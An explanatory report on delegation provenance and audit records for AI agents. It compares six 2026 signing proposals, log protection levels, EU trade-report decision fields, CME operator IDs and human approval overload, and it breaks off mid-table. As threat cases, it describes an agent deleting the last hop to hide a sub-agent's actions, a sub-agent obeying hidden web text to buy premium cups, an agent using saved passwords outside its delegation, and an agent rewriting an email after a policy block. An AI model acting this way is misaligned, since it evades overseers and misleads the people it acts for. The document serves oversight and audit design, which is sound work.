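Delegation provenance is verifiable evidence of who granted what authority to whom. The most important difference among six proposals from 2026 is whose key signs, because a signature is evidence only of what the key's holder recorded or agreed to.

**The issuer signs everything.** Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) creates a record that travels with the task. It begins with Alice's request, in her own words where possible, and the limits she declared. Each agent that handles the task then adds an entry, called a hop, with its name, the time and a summary of how it understood the job. A request can change along the way even if every agent stays within its authority, which Dalugoda compares to sending an intern out for a coffee and getting back a pound of beans. The summaries are meant to show where the change happened.

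In the current version, the issuer signs the original request and every hop with one key. The issuer is whoever creates the record on the person's behalf, such as the café company's server. The buying sub-agent submits its entry, and the issuer signs it. A hop that names the sub-agent therefore proves that the issuer recorded a claim about it but, as Dalugoda acknowledges, not that the sub-agent agreed to the task or even knew of it. Anyone who controls the issuer's key could invent an entire chain.

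Dalugoda plans to let agents optionally sign their own hops in a later version. The issuer's signature will remain the default because it is simpler. The first version of OAuth required every program to sign its requests, and developers found this so hard to get right that the second version dropped the requirement.

Each hop's signature also covers all the hops before it, so nobody can alter or remove one from the middle without detection. The end of the chain has no such protection. A planning agent could hide what its sub-agent did by deleting the last hop and presenting the shorter record, which would still pass verification. It could also hand over the task without adding a hop. To catch this, someone else needs an independent record, such as a dated fingerprint of the chain that the supplier saw. Dalugoda also recommends leaving the writing of hops to a component outside the agent's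 control, such as the gateway through which it reaches its tools.

Earlier versions of HDP let a service check the record before deciding whether to act. The October 2026 revision forbids this, because a second access system alongside the main one would give attackers another way in. A missing or broken HDP record is now something for an auditor to note, and a service must not refuse a request because of it.

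**The user signs before the agent starts.** *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) mainly addresses operators who depart from what the user agreed to. The operator first shows Alice the instructions it intends to give the agent, along with lists of permitted actions and prohibitions, and a time window. Alice signs all of this with her own key, ideally one locked inside her phone or computer. The signed receipt then goes to a public log where entries can be added but not deleted, and the agent may not begin until the log has confirmed and dated it.

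The receipt includes a fingerprint of the operator's instructions. If the operator later changes "buy the cheapest cups" to "prefer our partner's cups", the fingerprint no longer matches. Of the six proposals, this one gives the best evidence in a dispute between Alice and the contractor who runs her agent. But correcting a typing error also changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch alone doesn't show bad faith. The agent itself compares the instructions with the receipt, and because the operator runs the agent, Nelson adds an optional check by secure hardware. The receipt's required fields include Alice's public key but not her name, so another record has to connect the two.

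**A central server signs delegation receipts and stores the user's credentials.** In Sweeney's protocol, Alice deposits her credentials with a delegation server, and agents never see them. An agent proves its identity with its own key and receives a token that lasts at most an hour. To place an order, the agent sends a request to the server, which uses Alice's stored credential and returns only the result. Each time one agent passes authority to another, the server signs a receipt that links the old token to the new one and names both agents. These receipts are meant to prevent chain splicing, because a chain assembled from two different tasks would have no receipt joining them.

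A stolen token is of little use under this arrangement, because the thief would also need the agent's key. However, the supplier's records are no better than before, because the supplier receives an ordinary request made with Alice's credential, much as it would under impersonation. The delegation server records the agents' names, but to get them an investigator has to know that the server exists and persuade its owner to cooperate.

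**Each agent signs what it passes on.** In Prakash's protocol, Alice's system signs the first block of a token, which sets out the permissions and limits. The planning agent signs the next block, which names the sub-agent, narrows the limits and gives a reason for the grant. The sub-agent can then sign a final block with the result and the cost. The planning agent's block is better evidence of its role than an HDP hop, because the issuer couldn't have produced the block alone. But only the planning agent signs that block, so it doesn't show that the sub-agent accepted the job. Someone who copies the token could also use it until it expires, unless the connection has its own protection.

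Prakash tested working code against 600 simulated attacks in six categories, and the code rejected all of them. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the categories but missed the two that involved exceeding a limit on the number of hand-overs and leaving out the reason for one. Ordinary tokens have no rule about either, so this comparison mostly confirms that the code enforces its own rules. The rule about reasons is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only that the field not be empty. Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In ten runs with two live AI agents on one machine, the protocol added about 2.4 milliseconds to a 2.7-second task.

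*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is mostly about when and how to delegate. It defines delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority, which is more than any token can record. According to Prakash, the paper also proposes delegation tokens based on macaroons, a format in which each holder can add restrictions but not remove them. Macaroons use a shared secret instead of a signature. Checking one requires the secret that created it, so any service that can verify the chain could also forge one, which makes the chain poor evidence against that service.

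Reece's draft leaves the choice of signer open, because it contains requirements and no design.

| Proposal | Who signs | What they sign | When | Who can verify it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalugoda: HDP | The issuer | The person's request and limits, then each agent's entry | At the request, then at each hop | Anyone with the issuer's public key, offline | Individual IETF draft, October 2026; intended as informational |
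| Nelson: delegation receipts | The user | Permissions, prohibitions, time window, operator's instructions | Before the agent acts | Anyone with the receipt and its log entry | Individual IETF draft, May 2026; intended as informational; expiry date 4 November |
| Sweeney: credential delegation | The delegation server | Each token, and a receipt linking it to the last | At each grant | Anyone with the server's public key and the receipts | Individual IETF draft, July 2026; intended for the standards track |
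| Reece: cross-organisation delegation | Not specified | Not specified; the person's name and the narrowing of authority must be verifiable | Not specified | The receiving company, without contacting the first one | Individual IETF draft, August 2026; requirements only |
| Prakash: AIP | The person's system, then each delegating agent | Limits, recipient and reason for each grant | At each grant, and optionally on completion | Anyone who can obtain the public keys | Research paper, March 2026, with working code |
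| Tomašev and colleagues: delegation tokens | Nobody; a shared secret protects the token | Restrictions on the token's use | At each grant | Only services that hold the secret | Research paper, February 2026; no implementation |

The four IETF drafts are individual proposals, not accepted standards, and Sweeney counts several dozen such drafts on agent identity or delegation. The OAuth working group added agents acting for users to its official remit only in June 2026, so an operator who builds on one of these drafts now should expect it to change.

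Token exchange is probably enough for the café company's own systems if every agent has its own actor token and the authorization server keeps its records. Who signs matters more in a dispute with the company's contractor or supplier, because a chain signed only by the company's server is the company's own account of events. More signatures help only if different parties hold the keys. If the contractor runs both agents and holds both their keys, the second signature adds no independent evidence.

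### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on Alice's grant shows that someone used her key. If the key is locked inside her phone, that person is more likely to be Alice, but a colleague who knows her passcode could use it too. HDP's link to her is weaker because she signs nothing herself, so an investigator has to trust that the issuer checked who she was.

Even when Alice did sign, she may not have understood what she was granting. Reece distinguishes between which text the system committed to presenting, whether that text appeared on her screen, and whether she understood it. A signature can prove only the first. People often approve requests without reading them, and Alice would learn little from reading a grant written as "place_order" on "cup-supplier".

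The signature also doesn't show that the agent kept to the purpose of the grant. Suppose a supplier's web page contains hidden text that tells AI agents to choose its premium cups, and the buying sub-agent obeys. The sub-agent had permission to buy cups, the $49 order was under the limit, and every signature is valid. Prakash says the protocol doesn't address misuse within the granted limits, and Dalugoda leaves it to an auditor who can compare Alice's request with each agent's summary. The comparison would help if the sub-agent wrote "buying premium cups", but not if it wrote "buying cups as requested".

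Longer chains make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They worry that a small misreading by one agent will pass through all the agents after it, because each accepts any request that breaks no firm rule. The credentials would correctly record every step and identify Alice as the principal, but an overseer might wrongly infer that she wanted the result.

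In Prakash's protocol, the agent that did the work signs the report of the outcome, so the report is only as reliable as that agent. A second signature from the agent that assigned the job, or from an outside party, would be better evidence, but the protocol makes both optional.

### Services that accept a plain key

All of these schemes assume that the agent has no other way to access the account. If the buying sub-agent holds a proper delegation token but can also find Alice's saved password on the same computer, it can place an order with the password instead. Reece calls such access "ambient authority". The delegation chain remains valid and complete, but the order is not linked to it.

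For this reason Reece wants checking tools to report only that the delegation an agent presented was valid, never that it governed the action. If a tool can't rule out another route, it should report the stronger claim as undetermined. Most overseers won't be able to rule out other routes, at least at first.

Services with weak access controls are common. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by Knostic of about 2,000 servers running the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools. None required callers to prove who they were. The protocol has since gained an optional OAuth layer, so newer servers may check. But a chain that names Alice and both agents doesn't help if the server at the end of it accepts requests from anyone.

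An overseer can often detect this failure by comparing the service's log with the grants. If the supplier has 40 orders from Alice's account and the authorization server issued tokens for only 37 of them, three came by another route or the records are incomplete. The overseer can tell which orders can't be traced through the delegation chain, but not who placed them, and Alice may have placed some herself.

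Preventing the failure requires action by both the operator and the supplier. The operator can run agents on machines with no saved passwords, keys or open sessions. The supplier can require agents to use delegation tokens instead of ordinary logins, but only if it knows that an agent is logging in. When the sub-agent uses Alice's password, the supplier may be unable to distinguish it from Alice.

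## Keeping records that an outside investigator can check

Credentials establish what an agent had permission to do, but an investigator needs records to learn what it did, and most software doesn't record enough. An ordinary log lists executed actions, such as "payment executed, $46, 11:04". Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that such an entry doesn't connect the payment to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task reached the program that paid.

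### Why an ordinary log is not enough

Nian and colleagues give the example of a company log that shows an agent looking up customer records and then sending an email. Between those two entries, the agent tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent rewrote the text, and a human approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or the agent had found a way around a block.

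Logging more actions doesn't necessarily help. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no log entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if the café company requires a manager's approval for orders above $100 but its log has no approval field, an investigator can't tell from the log whether a $180 order was allowed, no matter how many entries it has.

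An agent's own record of who asked for each action and why would help the operator with debugging, but it wouldn't settle a dispute with a supplier. The operator usually controls the log and could edit it before handing it over. The agent's explanation also comes from the model whose behaviour is in question. Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that an agent recording itself can't give a third party "non-repudiation", meaning evidence that the agent's side can't later disown.

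Nian and colleagues define four levels of log protection. At level 0, someone can change entries without detection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder them. At level 2, each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry's contents (a fingerprint), so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At level 3, a digital signature lets outsiders check the log. Even at level 3, an operator that holds the signing key and the only copy could forge the whole log, much as an issuer could forge an HDP chain. Someone else therefore needs a copy or a fingerprint from before the dispute.

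### Separate records from each party

Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose that each party record its own part of an interaction. The user's software records requests and approvals. The agent records its actions and the tasks it hands to others. The outside service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. Another type of record tracks changes in permission, such as a new approval or a withdrawal, so that an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

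The records would be hard to match if each party used its own reference numbers, so the agents pass along a shared context with every request. It contains a trace number for the whole job, the number of the event that led to the request, and the identities of the acting agent and the person it acts for. The agents can put this context inside a delegation token or send it alongside the request.

In one of their examples, a traveller asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. They want a refund but can't tell which agent was at fault. With records from every party, an auditor could look for the point where the request changed.

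| Agent that changed the request | Last record with the cheap fare | First record with business class |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's | The traveller's original request | The message to the agency |
| The agency's | The message to the agency | The message to the airline |
| The airline's | The message to the airline | The airline's record of the ticket |

The messages between agents are the most important records to keep. The draft's sample delegation record lists who handed over the task, who received it, what permission went with it and when that permission expires. In the flight example, the permission might be "book_flight" at every step, whichever class the agents discussed. An operator that kept these records but not the messages could prove who dealt with whom, but couldn't locate the fault.

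The messages might also show that nobody changed the request. Perhaps the airline had only business-class seats left, and the agency's agent accepted one. The auditor would then look for the traveller's approval, which would make the refund claim much weaker. Without it, the auditor would have to ask whether the agency's agent had authority to accept a more expensive seat.

Two parties may also produce conflicting records. The traveller's agent might have recorded a request for the cheapest fare, while the agency recorded a request for business class. The draft allows each agent to send its records to the other's store as they work, over their existing connection. The agency would then have the traveller's version from before the dispute, so it could not easily claim that the traveller invented it afterwards.

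### Attestation and transparency logs

Records are harder to fake with attestation, an optional signed statement about where a record came from. In the weakest form, an agent signs its own record. In the strongest, secure hardware measures which software is running, and an outside verifier compares the measurement with the expected one. If an airline replaced its AI booking agent the morning after a complaint, an attestation from the day of sale would still identify the version that sold the ticket, but it wouldn't show whether that version's decision was sensible.

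A transparency log is an add-only register, like the public log that stores Nelson's delegation receipts. A recording service signs a record and submits it, or just its fingerprint, and the log returns a receipt. An investigator who later obtains the record can check that it matches what was logged. Once the log has accepted a record, the airline can't deny that the record existed at that time or swap in a different one.

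A false record can get a receipt as easily as a true one, though, and a receipt doesn't protect against changes made before the record reached the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz want parties to register important records before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. An investigator should therefore compare the time of the event with the time of registration. If the agency booked the flight at 10:00, received a complaint at 15:00 and registered its records at 18:00, it could have changed them after the complaint, so they are little better than a statement written then.

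The log's operator could also show different histories to different people. Where this is a serious risk, the draft recommends registering records with several logs and checking that they agree. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture has no similar remedy for a service that refuses to record what happened, or for operators who all collude.

Detailed records also create a privacy problem because they can contain the user's prompts, personal data and business secrets. Registering only fingerprints keeps the contents out of the log, although an entry still shows that something happened at a certain time. The shared trace number is a harder problem because it lets services link a user's activity, which is Flanagan's worry. A company could replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code before a request leaves its systems, and keep the key. An outside investigator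 would then need that company's cooperation to learn who was involved.

### Slow progress towards a standard

The September 2026 architecture is an individual proposal to the IETF that expires on 11 March 2027 unless its authors renew it. Even the field names in its sample records are placeholders.

By 20 May, Kühlewind and Birkholz were trying to create a shared standard. They had circulated a draft charter on IETF mailing lists and proposed a "Birds of a Feather" session, a one-off meeting that often tests whether there is enough support for a working group. Kühlewind filed the formal request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), on 22 May. In it, she argued that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened but give different organisations no common way to connect the parts. The IETF declined the request on 6 July,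 without giving a reason in its public history.

The group held the session at its next opportunity, the IETF meeting in San Francisco on 14–20 November. The agenda allotted 90 minutes and excluded presentations of draft solutions. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of what a working group should cover. The session therefore tested interest in the problem, and holding it didn't mean approval of this architecture. In early December, it was still unclear whether a working group would follow.

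In reply to the proposal in May, Sweeney asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use API keys or browser cookies instead of OAuth. Such chains are likely to be common for some time. If an audit standard covered only the OAuth steps, investigators would be unable to trace an order once an agent used the café company's shared key.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) defines two measures that an overseer could use to compare record systems. Both concern the chain of responsibility from the program that carried out an action back to the original principal. A chain counts as recovered only up to the first missing name.

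- **Attribution completeness** is the number of actions with a fully recovered chain, divided by the number of relevant actions.
- **Attribution chain depth** is the total number of names recovered, divided by the number of relevant actions.

Suppose the café company's agents place 10 orders. Each order's true chain has three names: the buying sub-agent, the planning agent and Alice. The records show all three names for seven orders, both agents but not Alice for two, and only the sub-agent for one.

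Completeness = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

Depth = (7 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) ÷ 10 = 26 ÷ 10 = 2.6

The highest possible depth here is 3 because every chain has three names. If a system had six-name chains and its records always left out the principal, its depth would be 5 and its completeness would be zero. Depth therefore means little unless the overseer also knows how long the true chains were.

A score can be low even when the principal is known. If a record names the sub-agent and Alice but not the planning agent between them, the recovered chain stops after one name, and the order counts as incomplete even though an investigator knows whom it was for. Someone who mainly wants to identify principals should keep a separate count of the records that do so.

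The most serious difficulty is counting the actions. If two more orders never reached the log, the true completeness is 7 ÷ 12, or about 0.58, but anyone working from the log alone would still calculate 0.7. The company would have to check the supplier's invoices to find the missing orders. The best way to measure either quantity is probably a trial in which the tester knows every action and every chain in advance.

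Nian and colleagues don't report completeness or depth for any real system. They support their argument with three other sets of results, all from tools that team members developed. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. The findings suggest that the projects' records would be unreliable, but the scan didn't test those records.

The second tool checks an agent's actions before they happen and keeps signed, linked records of them. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so keeping good records of the last step evidently adds little delay. But the tool recorded only the program that acted and its session, not the earlier agents or people in the chain, so it would have done little to improve the café company's score.

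The third tool hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can tell the agents apart when logs are missing. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, the figure was 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. The tool is useful as a last resort, but knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't establish who authorised it. The team hasn't yet fully audited a working system.

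### What official bodies ask for

The US government has so far asked questions about agents' records but imposed no duties. In NIST's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep verifiable, tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation. The proposed project would link agents to specific users and track where their instructions and data came from. It would start with agents inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it might not help much with a dispute like the flight booking.

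The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans to follow it with a demonstration project. Its cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, as announced on NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

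The EU AI Act imposes logging duties only on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. An agent that buys paper cups would not normally count as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

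The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

Neither NIST's paper nor these articles require an operator to record the principal behind each action. The Act requires events to be logged, but the only people it comes close to naming are those involved in remote biometric identification, where the log must identify whoever verified a match. That person may not have requested the search. A company could therefore comply with the Act's logging rules and still be unable to tell which manager gave an agent its task. Financial rules may require more. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive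 as examples of rules that require transactions to be attributable and authorised.

### Who keeps the records, and for how long

The simplest arrangement is for the operator to keep all the records. This is adequate for finding bugs, but in a dispute the other side has to trust the operator. An independent store provides better evidence, but it gives another company a collection of prompts and business secrets. For most purchases, a sensible compromise is for the operator to keep the contents and register a fingerprint of each record in an outside log. The operator could still delete a record, but could not alter it without detection. For large payments, it would be worth having an outside party hold an encrypted copy as well.

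Six months is too short for some disputes. Suppose the traveller bought the ticket on 10 January for a flight in September, and discovered on 1 August that it couldn't be cancelled. An agency that deleted its records after six months would have deleted these on 10 July. The log might still hold the message's fingerprint, but the message can't be recovered from it. The dispute period is a better guide, as it is for the records that connect an agent's identifiers, and the agency should keep the public keys and any identifier codes for as long as the messages. It should also set the deletion date in advance, because an investigator will reasonably be suspicious of an unscheduled deletion.

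### How missing records and clock errors show up

Suppose the auditor in the flight case obtains these three records, all with the same trace number.

```
record  follows  recorded by         time      event
r1      none     traveller's app     10:00:00  asks for a cheap flight
r2      r1       traveller's agent   10:00:04  sends the request to the agency
r4      r3       airline             10:00:02  issues a business-class ticket
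```

The airline's record refers to r3, which nobody has produced. That record probably belongs to the agency, so the auditor can ask for it there. If the agency refuses, the auditor can still check whether r2 contains a request for a cheap fare, which would clear the traveller's agent of changing the request. The auditor can also check whether the airline kept its own copy of the agency's message.

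The times are also inconsistent, because the airline seems to have issued the ticket two seconds before the traveller's agent made any request. At least one clock is probably wrong. If r3 is found and refers back to r2, the references establish the order without relying on the clocks. A two-second error would matter more if the traveller had cancelled the request at 10:00:03, since the ticket's validity might depend on whether it was issued before the cancellation. A receipt from a transparency log could help by establishing the latest time a record could have been created, but not the exact time of the event.

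As with HDP, a record missing from the end of a chain is harder to notice. If the airline's agent had also sold the traveller insurance and recorded nothing, the other records would look complete. Nian and colleagues similarly note that a log may not show whether a whole phase of an agent's work never happened or wasn't recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase, so that a start without an end would reveal an interruption. That wouldn't catch an agent that recorded neither, but the traveller's card statement would show the insurance charge.

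## Recording whether a person or a program made the decision

The café company could keep every record described so far and still not know who decided to buy the cups. A complete delegation chain can list Alice as the approver even if she clicked without thinking and decided nothing about the order.

Financial markets have dealt with a version of this problem for years, because programs place many orders under human supervision. EU rules require firms to identify the person or program that made each trading decision. The largest US futures exchanges instead require the identity of the person running or watching the program.

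### The two decision fields in an EU trade report

Under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), investment firms report their trades to a national regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), usually called RTS 22, sets out what each report contains. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm in the firm that chose to buy or sell a particular instrument. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the trade, such as which exchange to use or what conditions to attach to the order.

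The Commission requires both because a person or algorithm making either kind of decision may be responsible for market abuse. Consistent identifiers also let authorities compare the decision-maker with the buyers and sellers in other reports, according to *Guidelines on transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation* (2016) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. If a trader bought shares for themselves an hour before choosing the same shares for a large client order, the same personal code would appear in both reports.

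A person's code starts with their nationality, followed by a national identifier or, for some nationalities, a string made from their date of birth and name. The firm invents the code for an algorithm. That code must be unique to one set of computer code or trading strategy, and the firm can't later reassign it.

Suppose Lea Roy, a French trader born on 12 April 1990, works for a firm that trades with its own money. The firm's stock-picking algorithm proposes buying 5,000 shares in a company. Roy chooses the Paris exchange, sets a maximum price and releases the order. The main fields of the report, adapted from a template in FIA's *MiFID II Reporting Scenarios* (2017), might look like this.

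| Field | Content | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report status | NEWT (a new report) |
| 4 | Firm that executed the trade | The firm's identifier |
| 7 | Buyer | The firm's identifier |
| 16 | Seller | The clearing house's identifier |
| 29 | Trading capacity | DEAL (trading on its own account) |
| 30 | Quantity | 5000 |
| 36 | Venue | XPAR (Paris) |
| 57 | Investment decision within firm | STOCKPICK-07 |
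| 59 | Execution within firm | FR19900412LEA##ROY## |

The seller is a clearing house because the firm doesn't know who was on the other side of the trade.

Roy is in the report because she chose the exchange and the price limit. The report has no field for the person who released an order. If a routing program had made those choices and Roy had only pressed the button, field 59 would probably contain the program's code, and her name would appear in neither field. (A firm could argue that choosing the moment of release is a condition of the order.) Leaving out the person who released the order avoids the common mistake of treating that person as the one who picked the shares. But an investigator who wants to know which human let the order through would have to ask the firm for its logs.

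### Choosing one name when both took part

Roy might set the price while a routing program chooses the exchange, but field 59 holds only one of them. RTS 22 requires the firm to enter whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria the firm set beforehand. For example, the firm might enter a trader who changed the price, size or venue, and the program otherwise. An overseer should ask for a dated copy of the criteria, because a firm that writes them after a bad trade can pick whichever name suits it.

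The equivalent rule for field 57 covers only decisions that several people share, so it doesn't cover a case where the algorithm shortlists ten companies and Roy picks two. Entering Roy's code seems better than entering the algorithm's, because the shortlist alone would not have led to those purchases. But her code would hide the algorithm's part, which matters if the shortlist left out every sensible option.

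These fields are likely to remain in EU reports for some time. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) proposed no changes to the standard. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) listed fields that national regulators should stop prioritising, but fields 57 and 59 were not on the list. It also recommended replacing three overlapping reporting systems with one, but Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* (2026) puts the earliest start in the second half of 2031.

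The UK is moving away from naming people in some trade reports. Exchanges there must report trades for member firms that have no reporting duty, many of them foreign. Final rules from the Financial Conduct Authority, FCA (2026), which take effect in April 2028, let exchanges enter the code NPEX in these reports to show that a human decided, without saying who. If an algorithm decided, the exchange must still identify it. The FCA found that the names were prone to errors because exchanges don't directly oversee the people, and that collecting them might be discouraging foreign firms. If it needs a name, it plans to ask the firm or a foreign authority. This seems reasonable, since an unreliable name can mislead an investigator, but it will slow some inquiries.

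### Operator identifiers on US futures exchanges

CME Group runs four US futures exchanges, including the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Every order sent to its electronic trading platform must carry an operator ID, under rules explained in *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020). If someone enters an order by hand, the ID belongs to that person. If an automated system sends the order, the ID belongs to whoever is operating and monitoring the system at the time, even if somebody else designed it and switched it on.

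A group that runs a system together can share a "Team" ID, but a new shift with different members needs a new one. The notice rules out listing the person financially responsible for a system as head trader on every shift. A team member who has to enter an order by hand must use their own ID. The broker firms that connect traders to the exchange must make sure that records of who was behind each ID are kept for at least five years.

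This identifies a human who was supposed to be watching at the time, which the EU report does not. It can also mislead, because if Roy's algorithm traded overnight while a colleague watched it, the orders would carry the colleague's ID even though the colleague had made none of the decisions.

Each order also carries an indicator, described in CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), that shows whether it was manual or automated. "Manual" describes how the order reached the exchange, typically by keyboard, mouse or touchscreen. A trader who types in exactly what an AI agent recommended has therefore sent a manual order and followed the rule, but an overseer who took the indicator to mean that a human made the decision would be wrong.

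### How wrong entries come to light

CME Group's examiners look for problems such as operators they can't identify, misused IDs and inaccurate manual indicators. EU firms must regularly check their trade reports, including individual fields, against their trading desk's own records and promptly tell the regulator about errors. If the desk's log shows that Roy overrode the algorithm on 30 trades last month and field 57 contains the algorithm's code for all 30, those entries are probably wrong. This check won't reveal the errors if the log's entries were copied from the same faulty source.

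Penalties in related cases have concerned weak controls. The National Law Review's *CME Group Warns Market Participants to Supervise Automated Trading Systems* describes a trading firm that paid a $125,000 fine after a programming error made its system send more than 27,000 repeat requests in a day. The firm was fined for failing to supervise the system, and the fine didn't depend on whose name was on the messages. Writing before the current EU rules, Bannigan lists failings that the FCA had criticised in firms' trade reporting, including an inability to spot fundamental errors after installing new trading systems. Neither example shows how severely a regulator would treat a firm that put a trader's name on an algorithm's decision.

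Older mistakes may also stay in the data, because ESMA and the FCA are both reducing how far back firms must normally correct their reports, from five years to three. Firms must still keep the underlying records for five years.

### When an AI agent chooses or writes the algorithm

Algorithm codes work best for a program that follows the same strategy until somebody changes it. Suppose Roy's firm starts using a general AI agent that picks one of 20 existing strategies each morning. If field 57 contains the code of the chosen strategy, the report doesn't identify the agent that chose it. An investigator might then spend weeks examining a strategy that worked as designed but was the wrong choice that day.

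The firm could give the agent its own code instead, but one code would then cover everything the agent does. If the agent writes a new strategy every morning, each strategy arguably needs a separate code. After 250 trading days the firm would have 250 codes, and the reports wouldn't show that the same agent wrote all the strategies. RTS 22 also doesn't specify whether a new underlying model or a rewritten instruction makes the agent a different algorithm. The firm can record most of the missing information privately in a table that links each code to the agent, the model version and the instruction behind it.

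An agent outside the firm is harder to identify. Field 57 applies only when the firm makes the investment decision, either for itself or for a client who has given it permission to do so. If a customer's own AI agent picks shares and sends the order to a broker, the broker's report identifies the customer as the buyer and has no place for the agent. The report does have fields for someone who decides on the buyer's behalf, but the rule behind them refers only to a person. The UK's new rules add a code, DEAU, for trades in which a firm gives a client direct electronic access to the market. The code will show how the order arrived, but not whether a person or an agent at the client made the decision.

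Firms are also reluctant to pass decision-makers' details to one another. RTS 22 lets a firm report a trade for another firm that sends it the details of the order, including the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. In the UK, only 138 firms accepted orders on this basis in 2025, down from 164 the year before. Respondents to the FCA blamed the contracts and personal data involved. Companies whose agents trade with one another will probably meet the same resistance.

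### Four hundred approvals an hour

Many companies rely on human approval to keep agents under control. Reid and colleagues explain that the software running an agent can include checkpoints where the agent stops and waits for permission. They also list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of systems with many agents. Even a conscientious approver can't keep up when the volume of requests is high enough.

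Suppose Roy now approves 400 of the agent's orders an hour. She has an average of 9 seconds for each, including the time the screen takes to load. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, she could check 80 orders in the hour, or 20% of them, and would have no time to look at the other 320.

The average can be unfair to Roy, though. She might spend 4 seconds on each of 350 routine orders, which takes 1,400 seconds and leaves 2,200 seconds for the 50 unusual ones, or 44 seconds each. An overseer therefore needs a record of how long each approval took and what was on the screen. If the disputed order was open for two seconds and its details were behind a link that she didn't click, she almost certainly didn't review it. If it was open for a minute, she may have reviewed it or been away from her desk.

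The share of requests Roy approves is a poor measure by itself. Approving 99% could mean that she isn't reading them, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A better test is to slip in requests that a careful reviewer ought to reject, and block any she approves before they reach the market. If she approves 17 out of 20, she catches 15% of that kind of error. The result may not apply to subtler errors, and she may become more careful if she learns about the test.

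### When the approver takes the blame

If one of these orders loses a lot of money, Roy's name will be the easiest to find. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed, and describes how responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over the system. This can be unintended or deliberate. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, as the ethnography organisation EPIC summarises it, the human absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation survives.

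Elish had made a related criticism in an earlier talk, described in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*. Companies promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine, but in practice shared control is more complicated, especially when someone has to be held responsible for the result. An approval button can easily provide that assurance, and it can also give the company someone to blame.

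There is still a good case for holding Roy responsible for her approval. She may have been the only human who saw the order before it went out. If being busy always excused approvers, they would have little reason to read what they approve, and companies could fill the role with people whose signatures meant nothing. Roy also knew how fast she was working, and she could have complained or let the queue grow.

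I would weigh these by asking what she could have caught.

If the agent meant to buy 5,000 shares and the screen plainly showed 5 million, Roy could have caught the error in nine seconds and should answer for missing it. She might have needed an hour to find the error if the agent had misjudged the company's debts, and in that case the blame belongs mainly with whoever gave her 400 orders to approve. Punishing Roy for the second error would not give her replacement more than nine seconds to check each order.

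CME Group's rules are a possible model for putting this into practice. They let one person run as many automated systems as that person can effectively monitor, and someone covering unusually long hours must be able to show how they do it. A company could likewise be required to show that its approvers can review the number of requests it sends them. Whether Roy or her employer is legally liable is a separate matter.

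### A test for who decided

Instead of asking "who approved this?", an overseer can ask four narrower questions. Field 57 helps answer the second and an operator ID helps answer the fourth, but answering the first and third requires evidence from inside the company.

Suppose the head of Roy's desk tells the AI agent to reduce the firm's exposure to oil prices. The agent writes a strategy that sells the firm's shares in a shipping company at a large loss. Roy approves the sale after six seconds, having seen only the company's name, the quantity and the price.

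| Question | Evidence to look for | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The original instruction, in its exact words | The head of the desk |
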